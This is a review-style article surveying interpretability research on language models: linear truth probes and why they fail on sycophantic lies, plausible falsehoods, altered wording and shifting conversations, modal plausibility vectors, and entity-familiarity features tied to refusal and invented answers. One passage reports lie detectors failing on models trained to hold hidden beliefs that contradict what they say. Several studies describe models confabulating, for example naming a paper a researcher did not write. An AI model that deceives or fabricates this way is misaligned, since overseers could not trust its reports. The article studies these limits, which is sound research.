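Ying and colleagues suggest that probes struggle with sycophantic lies because of post-training, the training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. Using a somewhat different probe setting, they found that probes trained on the factual types scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the pretrained versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Post-training seems to make the models represent these lies less like other falsehoods. The questions may add to the difficulty, since many require calculation, and Poulis and colleagues also found that probes fail on such questions.

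### What joint training recovers

A single probe trained on all the datasets did about as well on each as the best individual probe. The reason is similar to the one for negation. Within one dataset, a direction specific to that dataset separates the labels as well as a general one, so training doesn't favor the general direction and the probe usually learns a blend of the two. Directions specific to one dataset don't work on the others, so a probe trained on many datasets has to rely on what they share. The failures in transfer therefore point to a problem with probes trained on too narrow a range of data.

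They also count against calling the shared direction "truth". To work on both ordinary and inverted statements, a linear probe needs a direction that puts true statements in a normal conversation on the same side as false statements from the pretend liar. "Appropriate to the conversation" describes that direction better than "true". Its existence does not settle whether the model also represents the facts independently of the conversation.

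Ying and colleagues could predict which probes would transfer by comparing their directions. The ordinary cosine between two probe directions w_A and w_B, a standard measure of how closely two vectors align, explained only 56% of the variation in AUROC (R² = 0.56). The following version explained 98%:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √((w_Aᵀ Σ w_A)(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B))

Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much they vary along each dimension and how the dimensions vary together. Most of the 8,192 dimensions hardly vary, so differences between two probes along those dimensions have little effect on how they classify statements. Suppose activations have only two dimensions, with variances of 100 and 1, and the probes are (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is −0.8, which suggests they classify very differently. The weighted cosine is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9), or about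 0.83, because both probes have the same weight on the dimension that varies most.

The weighted cosine equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe separates that data almost perfectly, another probe whose scores correlate closely with the first's will too. The 98% figure is therefore less surprising than it looks, but it does show that probes pointing in seemingly unrelated directions can detect much the same thing.

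To find out how many such directions exist, Ying and colleagues trained a joint probe, removed its direction from the activations, trained another, and repeated the process. Even the fifth general direction classified statements from all the datasets well. After removing the shared directions, they still found others that classified one dataset almost perfectly and the rest at close to chance. In a separate experiment, they erased the information that predicts one type of truth. Probes for the other types still worked on their own data but stopped transferring to some types and not others. The model therefore seems to have many partly overlapping truth directions, most of them shared by several kinds of statement but not by all.

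The general direction did not help the model give better answers. Ying and colleagues steered Llama-8B on 1,024 factual questions and measured the ratio of the correct answer's probability to that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Directions specific to one dataset raised the log of this ratio by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Both effects are small, changing the ratio by about 5% and 7%. The specific directions worked mostly by making the wrong answer less probable, while the general direction made both answers more probable but increased the wrong answer's probability more.

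Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction combines variation related to facts with variation related to sycophancy, and steering with the sycophancy direction did even more harm. Marks and Tegmark's direction had strongly changed a model's verdicts, but they had asked the model to judge statements, not recall answers. Ying and colleagues' result is therefore evidence against the general direction controlling recall. Whether the model uses its more specific truth directions remains open, though the small positive effects are modest evidence that it does.

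In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested lie detectors on models whose training gave them hidden beliefs that contradicted their statements. Across 31 open models, two activation probes and two other detectors were better at detecting lies requested in a prompt when the models were more capable. Both probes did much worse on the 13 models with hidden beliefs. Only a judge that read the models' written reasoning still did well, partly because Cooney used that reasoning to verify the beliefs. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes. This is a limit of the detectors, because the written reasoning indicates that these models do hold the information.

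### Plausible falsehoods and the model's own answers

Many datasets make falsehoods too easy to spot. Azaria and Mitchell's dataset includes "The zebra uses flying for locomotion", which a model could reject as absurd without knowing much about zebras. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) reproduced Azaria and Mitchell's results, then built a version of the dataset with more plausible falsehoods.

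They took a true statement and replaced the correct value with each alternative from the same table of facts. For each version, they computed the model's perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability per token, which is low when the wording is probable. If the true sentence was not among the 10% with the lowest perplexity, they dropped the fact, reasoning that the model probably didn't know it. They then sampled a false sentence from those whose perplexity was less than 10% above the true one's, favouring the most probable.

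The table below compares accuracy at the layer that worked best on the original statements (layer 16 for Llama-2-7B and layer 20 for OPT-6.7b). The first three rows are averages over the five subjects that appear in both versions of the dataset.

| Trained on | Tested on | Llama-2-7B | OPT-6.7b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random falsehoods | Random falsehoods | 83% | 72% |
| Random falsehoods | Plausible falsehoods | 74% | 65% |
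| Plausible falsehoods | Plausible falsehoods | 77% | 64% |
| The model's own trivia answers | The model's own trivia answers | 59% | 58% |

Accuracy fell on plausible falsehoods but stayed well above chance, even though the false sentences often had lower perplexity than the true ones. A preference for probable wording would therefore not have helped the probes. This is some of the more direct evidence that activations separate known facts from falsehoods that merely sound right. The drop also shows that absurd falsehoods had inflated the earlier scores, especially for animals, where accuracy on Llama-2-7B fell from 79% to 58% for the probe trained on random falsehoods. However, the new animal set has only 116 statements, and perplexity is an imperfect measure of plausibility because it depends on wording as well as content.

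For the last row, Servedio and colleagues asked the model each trivia question ten times and had GPT-4o mini grade the answers. They kept only the questions the model got right about half the time, so that each question supplied both true and false answers. The probes did little better than guessing on these questions.

The selection of questions is probably a bigger problem than the fact that the model wrote the text. When Servedio and colleagues reproduced an earlier test on 245 sentences written by OPT-6.7b, the AUROC was 0.77 at the last layer. Bao and colleagues also report that probes trained on simple statements transfer to trivia answers sampled from Llama-3.1-8B. But Servedio and colleagues kept only questions on which the model wavers, which removed every fact that it recalls reliably. Their result is therefore evidence against probes as detectors of errors on half-learned facts,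 and perhaps against the model having a clear signal for such facts, but it provides little evidence about well-attested ones.

### Unfamiliar wording

If a model has learned a fact well, a few typos should not keep a probe from detecting it. Haller and colleagues tested this by adding typos and stray punctuation to statements, rearranging them into the word order Yoda uses in *Star Wars*, and translating them into French and Spanish. They trained new probes on each altered dataset so that a low score would not simply reflect an old probe's failure on unfamiliar text.

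On Azaria and Mitchell's original statements, probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an AUROC of at least 0.96. The AUROC fell as typos, punctuation and changes in word order raised the statements' perplexity. The same happened with three other datasets and most of the ten models. When the model was asked whether each statement was true, its answers deteriorated even faster than the probes did. Scores for exam questions that the model answered correctly in their original form started higher but fell at about the same rate.

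Haller and colleagues conclude that the truth signal depends on superficial resemblance to the training text. Because they retrained the probes, their result is stronger evidence against a robust signal in the model than a failure of transfer would be. Another possible explanation is that an altered statement may contain less usable information, for instance when a typo makes a name unrecognisable. Garg demonstrated the general problem using small transformers trained on a statistical task. When the data changed, the share of variance that a probe could explain fell from 0.64 to 0.40. But the maximum share explainable from the full input also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, so the model was still capturing a similar share of what was available.

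Two of Haller and colleagues' results also complicate the explanation. Translation reduced the AUROC sharply without raising perplexity, so unusual text cannot be the whole cause. Results were also no more robust for subjects with lower perplexity, which they take to be better covered in training. The separation between true and false statements held up well for sociology and marketing, but for history, where statements tend to be longer, it was good at first and then deteriorated quickly. The experiments show that the signal is fragile, but they do not show that it depends on how well attested each fact is.

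### Facts that change sides in a conversation

A truth direction also depends on the text around a statement. Poulis and colleagues compared probes trained on bare statements with probes trained on the same statements placed between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". For simple facts, the two directions were almost perpendicular in some layers, and probes trained on bare statements lost much of their accuracy there. When they removed the word "Answer", the direction moved most of the way back. The change seems to come from the model preparing a reply, not from a different assessment of the fact.

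Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured how far the truth direction turns when a passage of text precedes the statement. They instructed four models to write in support of a statement or against it, with and without the passage. For each statement, they subtracted the activation for the false position from the activation for the true position to get a truth vector. The vectors with and without a passage were nearly perpendicular in the early layers. The angle between them was smallest in the middle layers, though it never reached zero, and then either stayed about the same or widened again. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned in training turned the vector further than passages that agreed with it.

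Even strings of random characters changed the angle, and in the two smaller models they often changed it as much as relevant text did. A fixed probe could therefore fail after almost any long prompt, even if the model's assessment of the statement had not changed. The vectors are also limited as evidence because the model was instructed to argue for a given side, so each vector mixes the truth of the statement with the position the model is about to take.

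Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found that some facts can move from the true side of a truth direction to the false side during a conversation. They fitted probes to Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, using yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" They supplied both answers and recorded the activation at the word "Yes" or "No". Their margin score adds up, over all questions, how much higher the correct answer scores than the incorrect one, so a negative margin means that the incorrect answers score higher overall.

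In the simplest case, the user announced that it was "opposite day", two examples of reversed answers followed, and the margin then became negative for basic science questions. The failure came at least partly from the probe, because Lampinen and colleagues could find a direction that stayed correct in both settings when they included opposite-day examples in the training data. The original direction had presumably detected which answer the model was supposed to give.

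The improved direction still reversed in two longer conversations, one in which the model discusses its own consciousness and another in which it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. Other models or human writers had supplied the text, which Lampinen and colleagues replayed to Gemma as if it had taken part. A conversation that Gemma really held about consciousness had a similar effect. By the end, the margin was negative for questions about the conversation's topic but stayed positive for general science facts. Gemma's answers changed too (see the accuracies below).

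| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 36% | Not tested |
| Chakras | 78% | Not tested | 0% |

The chakra questions make the clearer case, because whether a language model is conscious is open to dispute. Lampinen and colleagues think that the model adapts its representations to the role it is playing, and two further results support this. The margin swung back and forth in a scripted argument between two models about whether they were conscious, as Gemma took each part in turn. When the chakra conversation ended with the model criticising its own earlier replies, the margin moved part of the way back, so the model had not lost the information. The margin changed much less after stories that were clearly fiction.

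A badly trained probe doesn't explain this result, because the direction had already passed the opposite-day test. The result is strong evidence that a direction researchers read as "factual" can instead track what the current speaker would assert. It doesn't rule out a more stable signal elsewhere in the activations, which a probe trained on many kinds of conversation might find. Smaller models may not avoid the problem. Gemma 3 4B showed little change, but Lampinen and colleagues could not tell whether its representation was more stable or the model was just worse at following the conversation.

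The same instability affects steering. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction that pushed Gemma towards answering "Yes" to the chakra questions when there was no earlier conversation, but towards "No" when they applied it after the chakra conversation.

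## How models represent what is possible, unlikely or impossible

Absurd falsehoods inflated the scores of some truth probes. A separate line of research examines how models represent what could happen, rather than what is true. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sorts events into four modal categories. Philosophers use "modal" to describe claims about what could or must be true.

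| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Probable | Possible and commonplace | Chilling a drink using ice |
| Improbable | Possible but not commonplace | Chilling a drink using snow |
| Impossible | Breaks a law of nature, but might happen in a world with different laws | Chilling a drink using fire |
| Inconceivable | Makes too little sense to be possible or impossible in any world | Chilling a drink using yesterday |

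Other papers often count inconceivable events as impossible. "The laptop bought the teacher" is inconceivable in this scheme because buying requires a living buyer, but the two studies of sentence probability below call such sentences impossible.

### What sentence probabilities can separate

The simplest test of whether a model has learned what can happen uses only its output. The log probability of a sentence is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

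log P(sentence) = Σ log P(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)

If the model has learned which events are possible, "chilled a drink using ice" should score higher than "chilled a drink using fire".

Lepori and colleagues took their main dataset from an earlier study that compared models' probabilities with human judgements. People readily distinguished impossible events from inconceivable ones, and the models' probabilities also differed between the two. The probabilities also predicted people's likelihood ratings across the categories. The study did not establish whether people regard inconceivable events as a separate category or as extremely unlikely ones.

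In *Event knowledge in large language models*, Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022) measured how often a model prefers the more plausible of two sentences with the same words in a different order. They tested five models, from BERT to the 30-billion-parameter MPT.

| Sentence pair | Models correct | People correct |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher bought the laptop / The laptop bought the teacher | 93–98% | 100% |
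| The nanny tutored the boy / The boy tutored the nanny | 74–84% | 95% |

The models were therefore nearly perfect when one sentence made no literal sense, and clearly worse than people when it was only unusual.

Comparing sentences that use different words is harder still, because word frequency and sentence length have a large effect on the score. When Kauf and colleagues compared pairs such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The instructor purchased the computer", people's plausibility ratings for the two versions correlated at 0.90, while the models' scores correlated at only 0.27 to 0.56.

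Even within a pair, a model can give the wrong sentence the higher probability. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) tested 35 pretrained models on endings for sentences such as "The cure for the disease was discovered by the...". The models usually gave "doctor" a higher probability than "stamp". But they all performed at or below chance on pairs like "guest", which is unusual but possible, and "medication", which can't discover anything.

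"Medication" is closely related to cures and diseases. Related words are usually a good guess for what comes next, so training rewards a preference for them. Michaelov and colleagues followed ten Pythia models, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, through their training and found that the error persisted. Accuracy generally improved on the other comparisons but never rose above chance on this one.

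Context causes further difficulty. Without context, all the models in *Unpredictable But Expected* (2026) gave plausible sentences a higher probability than implausible ones. They were less consistent in raising the probability of an odd sentence when the context made it reasonable.

### How a modal difference vector works

These failures could mean that models don't represent plausibility well, or that they do but other influences on the next token hide it. To find out which, Lepori and colleagues looked for representations of plausibility in the models' activations.

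They began with pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "Someone built a bridge out of steel" and "Someone built a bridge out of soup". They ran each sentence through the model separately and recorded the activation at the final full stop. For each pair, they subtracted the activation for the impossible sentence, r⁻, from the activation for the probable one, r⁺. The modal difference vector is the average over all n pairs:

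v = (1/n) Σ (rᵢ⁺ − rᵢ⁻)

This is the same calculation that gives a difference-of-means truth direction. The four categories form six pairings, each with its own vector. Lepori and colleagues chose a layer for each vector by building it from four fifths of the pairs and testing it on the rest, repeating this until every pair had been used for testing.

To classify a new pair, such as chilling a drink with ice and chilling it with fire, they compute r · v for both sentences and label the one with the higher value as probable. Guessing would be right half the time. Comparing two sentences is easier than labelling a single one, because whatever the two share affects both values. The comparison with sentence probability is still fair, since that method also only ranks two sentences.

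The dataset's creators estimated that sentences from all four categories are about equally common in natural text, which makes it less likely that a vector merely detects how often such sentences appeared in the model's training data.

### Vectors against probabilities

Lepori and colleagues tested the vectors, without refitting them, on three other datasets. Some of the new events were impossible for biological rather than physical reasons, such as a person being born with two wings. In the original dataset, most of the inconceivable events were inconceivable because of an abstract noun, as in baking a cake inside a sigh, while the new ones had objects performing human actions, such as a laptop buying a teacher.

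Five of the 11 models had at least 2 billion parameters. Averaged over these five, the vectors matched or beat sentence probability on every pairing of categories in the new data, sometimes by a wide margin. They also beat random directions and the directions along which activations vary most in ordinary text. Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026), an announcement of the study, reports that the vectors were roughly 85% accurate even for the most similar categories, such as improbable and impossible.

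The new data included the sentences on which Michaelov and colleagues had found that probability fails. In one pair, either a traveller or a microscope funds scientific research. "Microscope" is more closely related to research, and probability again tended to be higher for the wrong sentence in such pairs, but the vectors Lepori and colleagues had built distinguished them reliably. The vectors also distinguished sentences that use the same words in a different order, such as those about the teacher and the laptop. None of the other methods did well on both tests.

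This is the best evidence that the vectors measure more than fluency. Activations do contain information about fluency. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) used linear regression to recover a substantial part of a text's log probability from them. But if a modal difference vector were only an indirect measure of log probability, it would have favoured the microscope too.

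Grammar is also an unlikely explanation. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) describes probes trained to tell whether a sentence is grammatical, using only plausible sentences. Their accuracy was on average only 1.06 percentage points lower on implausible sentences. Models therefore seem to represent whether a sentence is grammatical largely separately from whether it describes a plausible event.

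The microscope test concerns inconceivable events, though, which are the easiest category to recognise. The comparison with human judgements below is more informative about the finer distinction between improbable and impossible events.

### When the vectors appear

The vectors worked less well in models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, where sentence probability was better at separating probable events from inconceivable ones. Lepori and colleagues conclude that these smaller models have no single direction that covers both inconceivable examples, the cake in the sigh and the laptop that buys a teacher.

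The distinctions appear in a consistent order. Models first distinguish inconceivable events from the other three categories, then probable events from impossible ones, then probable from improbable, and finally improbable from impossible. Lepori and colleagues found this order when they compared smaller models with larger ones, earlier layers with later ones, and successive training checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, an open model. Young children also struggle to tell improbable events from impossible ones.

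The earlier study found that sentence probabilities follow the same order during training, but saw no substantial change with model size. Larger models may therefore represent these distinctions better internally without that improvement appearing in the probabilities they assign to sentences.

### Where people disagree

People sometimes disagree about which category an event belongs to. For example, some consider it possible to stay awake for five days, while others consider it impossible. Lepori and colleagues tested whether models' activations reflect this disagreement.

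They measured each sentence along three vectors: probable–improbable, improbable–impossible and impossible–inconceivable. They then trained a logistic regression to predict from these three numbers what share of people would choose each category. When predicting the responses to a sentence, they left that sentence out of the training data. A second regression used only the sentence's log probability. The table shows some results for Google's Gemma-2-9B on a dataset where people chose between "possible" and "impossible".

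| Event | People answering "possible" | Predicted from vectors | Predicted from probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| Cleaning a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| Cleaning a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| Staying awake for five hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| Staying awake for five days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| Staying awake for five years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

Predictions from probability hardly change between five hours and five years, while predictions from the vectors fall steadily, as people's answers do. These are selected examples, but the vectors also did better than the alternatives across the three datasets of human judgements. Three random directions or three directions of high variance did worse, so having three numbers instead of one doesn't explain the advantage.

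In Brown University's announcement, Lepori says that where people split evenly between "impossible" and "improbable", the models also assigned roughly 50%. That figure came from the regression, which was trained on people's answers to other sentences. The result is evidence that the activations contain the information needed to predict human disagreement, but it doesn't show whether the model would express the same uncertainty if asked.

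The three vectors also seem to measure partly different things. On the dataset with all four categories, removing any one of them made the predictions significantly worse. This suggests that plausibility is not a single scale, although three noisy measurements of one scale would also predict better than two. The vectors also differed in how they correlated with other human ratings. Position along the probable–improbable vector correlated strongly with how likely people thought an event was, while position along the impossible–inconceivable vector correlated mainly with how easily people could picture the scene. The improbable–impossible vector is harder to interpret because it correlated with several ratings, including likelihood, ease of imagining and grammaticality.

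Whether models use these directions when they write is less certain. Lepori and colleagues multiplied a vector by five and added it to the activations of two small models as they completed 30 sentence openings. Gemma-2-2B normally continued "Someone fed the child with a" with phrases such as "spoon" or "bottle of milk". When steered towards the impossible, it produced "new song", "video game" and "snake". Other attempts failed, as when Llama-3.2-3B was steered towards the inconceivable but still had someone hit a ball with a "bat" or a "club".

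On average, the unsteered model assigned the continuations lower probability as the steering target moved from improbable to impossible to inconceivable. But any strong disturbance could make a model write less probable text, and this test did not include random directions for comparison. Lepori and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

### Ordinary events that never happened

Some related work uses "plausibility" differently. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025), the "plausible" and "implausible" groups are statements that the model judged true or false, so the results bear more on truth directions than on the categories above. By contrast, *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) reports that falsehood and impossibility are distinct in the model it examines. It also cautions that, for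 a language model, "impossible" may just mean incompatible with constraints learned from text.

Modal difference vectors come from sentences that have no truth value for a model to recall. "Someone chilled a drink using ice" names no person, place or date, so there is no specific event for a source to confirm or refute. The vectors capture which kinds of event are ordinary, and constructing them doesn't require the model to have information about whether a given event took place.

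Charles Darwin studied medicine in Edinburgh. The claim that he studied it in Glasgow is false, but both claims belong in the probable category because both cities had medical schools. A vector that measured plausibility alone should give them about the same score. To tell them apart, a model needs to have learned something about Darwin. It may well have that information, and the experiments with plausible falsehoods suggest that activations often reflect it, but modal difference vectors are not evidence of this.

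Kauf and colleagues included a similar case as a control. "The cheerleader kissed the quarterback" and "The quarterback kissed the cheerleader" are both plausible, and the models gave them comparable scores, as people did. If only one of the kisses had happened, a reader could not tell which from general knowledge about cheerleaders and quarterbacks.

Text is also a poor guide to what is ordinary. *Modeling Event Plausibility with Consistent Conceptual Abstraction* (2021) notes that people seldom state the obvious, so "a person dying" is more likely to appear in text than "a person breathing". Most ordinary events are never recorded, while some very unlikely ones are widely reported. For example, Tsutomu Yamaguchi survived the atomic bombings of both Hiroshima and Nagasaki. A detector that used plausibility as a substitute for truth would probably rank that fact below the false claim about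 Darwin and Glasgow.

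## How models detect unfamiliar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found features in Google's Gemma 2 models that respond to whether the model can recall facts about a name, such as where Darwin studied. Most later work on entity familiarity builds on theirs.

### Finding the features

Ferrando and colleagues took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They had the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma models complete statements about each one's attributes, such as a film's director. They labeled an entity "known" if the model got at least two attributes right and "unknown" if it got every one wrong, and discarded the rest. They acknowledge that these labels are rough. A model can guess an attribute correctly for a player who wasn't in its training data, or get the tested attributes wrong for a player it has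 learned other facts about.

They then recorded the activation at the last token of each name and used sparse autoencoders to break it into features. Each feature's separation score is the share of known names that activate it minus the share of unknown names that do:

s = f_known − f_unknown

To find a feature that works for all four entity types, the researchers chose the one whose lowest score across the types was highest. A feature that scores 0.9 on players, films and cities but 0.1 on songs therefore ranks below one that scores 0.6 on all four. They repeated this with the sign reversed to find a feature for unknown names. The best features came from the middle layers.

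In Gemma 2 2B, the top unknown-entity feature fires on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and the made-up Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine", while the top known-entity feature fires on the real versions. Since "20 Angry Men" consists of common words, the unknown-entity feature can't be reacting only to rare tokens. The unknown-entity feature also fired more often on 283 song titles released after the models' training data ended. But models recall more about popular names, so features chosen this way could also be tracking popularity.

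### Refusals, invented answers and attention

Google had trained the chat version of Gemma 2 to decline some questions it could not answer. Ferrando and colleagues asked the 2-billion-parameter version 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the unknown-entity direction to the model's activations raised its refusal rate to almost 100%, and also made it decline a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known-entity direction reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player the model declined to discuss without the change.

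The added vectors were about twice as long as the activations, and a change that large could have unnatural effects. A second experiment by Ferrando and colleagues is more convincing on this point. They edited the model's weights so that no component could write along the unknown-entity direction, and refusals fell sharply. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The autoencoders and the selected features came from the pretrained model, yet the features affect refusals in the chat model. Chat training therefore seems to have connected refusal to a signal the pretrained model already had.

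Ferrando and colleagues identified refusals by stock phrases, but a model can open with such a phrase and still not decline the question. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, steered Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B until every answer opened like a refusal, but only about a third went on to decline. Forcing the model to begin with the same words, without changing its activations, led it to decline at the same rate, so steering apparently changed little in this model beyond the opening words.

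The Gemma features also affect recall. Attention heads copy information between token positions. When Gemma answers a question about an entity, early heads gather the parts of the name at its last token. Later heads extract an attribute from that token and carry it to the position where the answer begins. Ferrando and colleagues found that these later heads attend less to unknown names than to known ones. Adding the unknown-entity direction reduced their attention even to known names, and adding the known-entity direction increased it. The researchers compared these effects with those of random directions.

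These features had much less effect when Gemma 2 2B was asked directly whether it knew an entity. It leaned towards "Yes" for unknown entities, as in "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown?", and steering shifted its answers only slightly. Recent models do better but still sometimes answer that they recognise synthetic names. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna did so for 14% to 20% of these names, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 for about 5%.

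### Refusal as the default

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in 2024. They trained a more interpretable network to imitate parts of the model, then used it to map which features promote or suppress one another on a given prompt. They checked these maps by changing the same features in the original model.

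When given only the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", Haiku guessed "Pickleball", much as a model guesses a birthday it has not memorised. When a user asked in a chat which sport Batkin plays, the model apologised and said it could not find a sports figure by that name.

In the chat version, Lindsey and colleagues found that features active in any conversation with a user promote a group of "can't answer" features. A group of "unknown name" features, which any name seems to activate, promotes them further. The model therefore declines by default, which Anthropic described as counter-intuitive. When the question is about Michael Jordan, "known answer" and "known entity" features suppress both groups, and the model answers "Basketball".

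Boosting the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt made the model name a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Suppressing them in the Jordan prompt sometimes made the model produce words such as "Underspecified". But boosting the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse to answer about Jordan, and most of the effects required changes much larger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. They also report that their method satisfactorily explains only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

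Other models don't necessarily refuse by default. Kazei put 784 questions to Qwen3-1.7B, including 153 about obscure facts that were probably in its training data. The model refused none of these 153 and got about two thirds of them wrong. All 147 of its refusals were on questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all of those questions mention a year. Kazei found a feature for the opening of a refusal but none that stood out for invented answers. This is consistent with a model that answers by default and refuses only when something triggers a refusal.

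In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They compared each model's scores for the most likely token that would start an answer and the most likely token that would start a refusal, then traced the difference to individual components. Components in earlier layers shifted the difference towards answering, and later ones shifted it towards refusing, but often not enough to reverse it. On average, the models still favoured answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. This suggests that a model can internally detect that it should decline and still answer, though the result may not apply to unfamiliar names, because the questions either had no definite answer or lacked a necessary passage.

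### A famous researcher and a paper he did not write

Entity familiarity can't distinguish a true statement about Obama's birthplace from a false one if both begin with his name, because a model reads from left to right and its activations at the name are identical. Familiarity also can't show whether a model knows the answer to a question, because the model can recognise a name without knowing the requested fact.

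In an example from Lindsey and colleagues, a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. The model answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When the user asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of Lindsey's co-authors, the model said it could not confidently name a paper.

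The "known answer" features stayed inactive for Batson's name, so nothing suppressed the "can't answer" features. Karpathy's name activated several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features, though more weakly than Jordan's did. These features suppressed the refusal, and the model then had to produce a title. It had learned that Karpathy works on deep learning, and the ImageNet paper is among the best known in that field. When Lindsey and colleagues strongly suppressed the "known" features, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model eventually refused.

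Karpathy, the paper and their shared field all appear in many texts, which makes the claim plausible even though the claim itself is not well-attested. The "known answer" features seem to have responded to Karpathy's name rather than to whether the model could recall a paper by him. This is only one prompt, but it shows how a familiarity signal can cause a false answer by turning off the mechanism that would have prevented it.

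### Familiarity and reliability in the same models

Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, measured both familiarity and reliability in four models from Bielik, a family of Polish language models. The test covered athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 fabricated ones in each group. Brzezinka asked the models to say in one sentence who or what each name was.

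Brzezinka's main measures need no training labels. They record how widely activity is spread over the neurons in a layer at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. If aᵢ is the activation of neuron i, its share of the total is pᵢ = aᵢ² / Σaⱼ², and the inverse participation ratio is

IPR = Σ pᵢ²

Activity spread evenly over 100 neurons gives an IPR of 0.01, and activity spread evenly over 10 gives 0.1. The hypothesis is that recalling a known entity produces more concentrated activity. The other measure is the entropy of the same shares. The table compares the models' answers about the famous athletes with the better of these two measures and with a linear probe. An athlete counts as correct only if all five sampled answers passed.

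| Model | AUROC, famous or fabricated | Same, linear probe | Correct, strict grading | Correct, lenient grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.946 | 0.991 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5B | 0.984 | 1.000 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7B | 0.957 | 0.990 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11B | 0.972 | 0.997 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

The smallest model separates famous from fabricated athletes almost as well as the largest, but under strict grading it doesn't answer reliably about any of them. In a typical error, it credits the footballer Robert Lewandowski with a world championship he never won. Strict grading exaggerates the problem somewhat because it also penalises answers that hit the length limit. However, scores under lenient grading rise just as clearly with model size.

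The wording of the invented names doesn't explain the separation, since the signal also separated famous athletes from obscure ones, all with real names, with an AUROC of at least 0.97. It was worse at separating obscure athletes from fabricated ones (0.70 to 0.82), so it is a poor test of whether a person exists.

Brzezinka also tested whether a model's errors about famous athletes could be predicted from its activations, with inconsistent results. The best credible score was an AUROC of 0.93 for a probe on the largest model, but only nine athletes were in the error group, and some of the other probes did worse than a probe trained on shuffled labels. A test of 42 athletes is too small to rule out a signal for reliability, but it does show that probes can detect familiar names almost perfectly without errors being comparably detectable.

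The Bielik models also made almost no use of their familiarity signal. Brzezinka found two refusals and one hedged answer among 2,520 answers about athletes, two thirds of them about obscure or invented people. The prompts asked for a single sentence, which may have discouraged refusals, but Google's Gemma-4-12B, given the same prompts, refused all five times it was asked about 24 of the fabricated athletes, 28 of the obscure ones and 7 of the famous ones.

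In Brzezinka's follow-up, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), steering Gemma-4-12B away from familiarity raised its refusal rate on famous athletes from 24% to 100%. Steering it towards familiarity lowered the rate on obscure and fabricated athletes from 73% to 0%, and the model wrote fluent biographies of them. Steering with random vectors of the same length never caused a refusal and often produced nonsense. The familiarity vector was derived from the same athletes used in the test, so the effects may be somewhat inflated.

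Even Gemma-4-12B's refusals don't depend only on how familiar a name is. On a larger set of names, it refused 52% to 64% of questions about real people but only 3% of those about cities. Brzezinka attributes this to a general caution about biographies. Whether a model answers or refuses is therefore only weak evidence of whether it has the information.

### Predicting whether one fact will come back

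For many names, a model knows some facts but not others. Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025), in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, found that Gemma 2 2B recalled at least one attribute but failed to recall at least one other for 1,865 of 3,669 entities. They therefore labelled each fact separately. Their probe reads the activation after the entity and the requested attribute but before the answer, for example after "The director of the movie Inception is". Its AUROC on test facts was about 0.90 in both Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

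This suggests that models encode more than whether a name is familiar, but the criterion for labeling a fact "known" was loose. A fact qualified if more of the correct answer's tokens were among the model's 500 most likely predictions than in the bottom 30% of its vocabulary. A director's name could rank 400th and still count, although the model would almost never write it. The probe may therefore separate answers that the model ranks fairly high from those it ranks very low, which is easier than predicting whether it will answer correctly.

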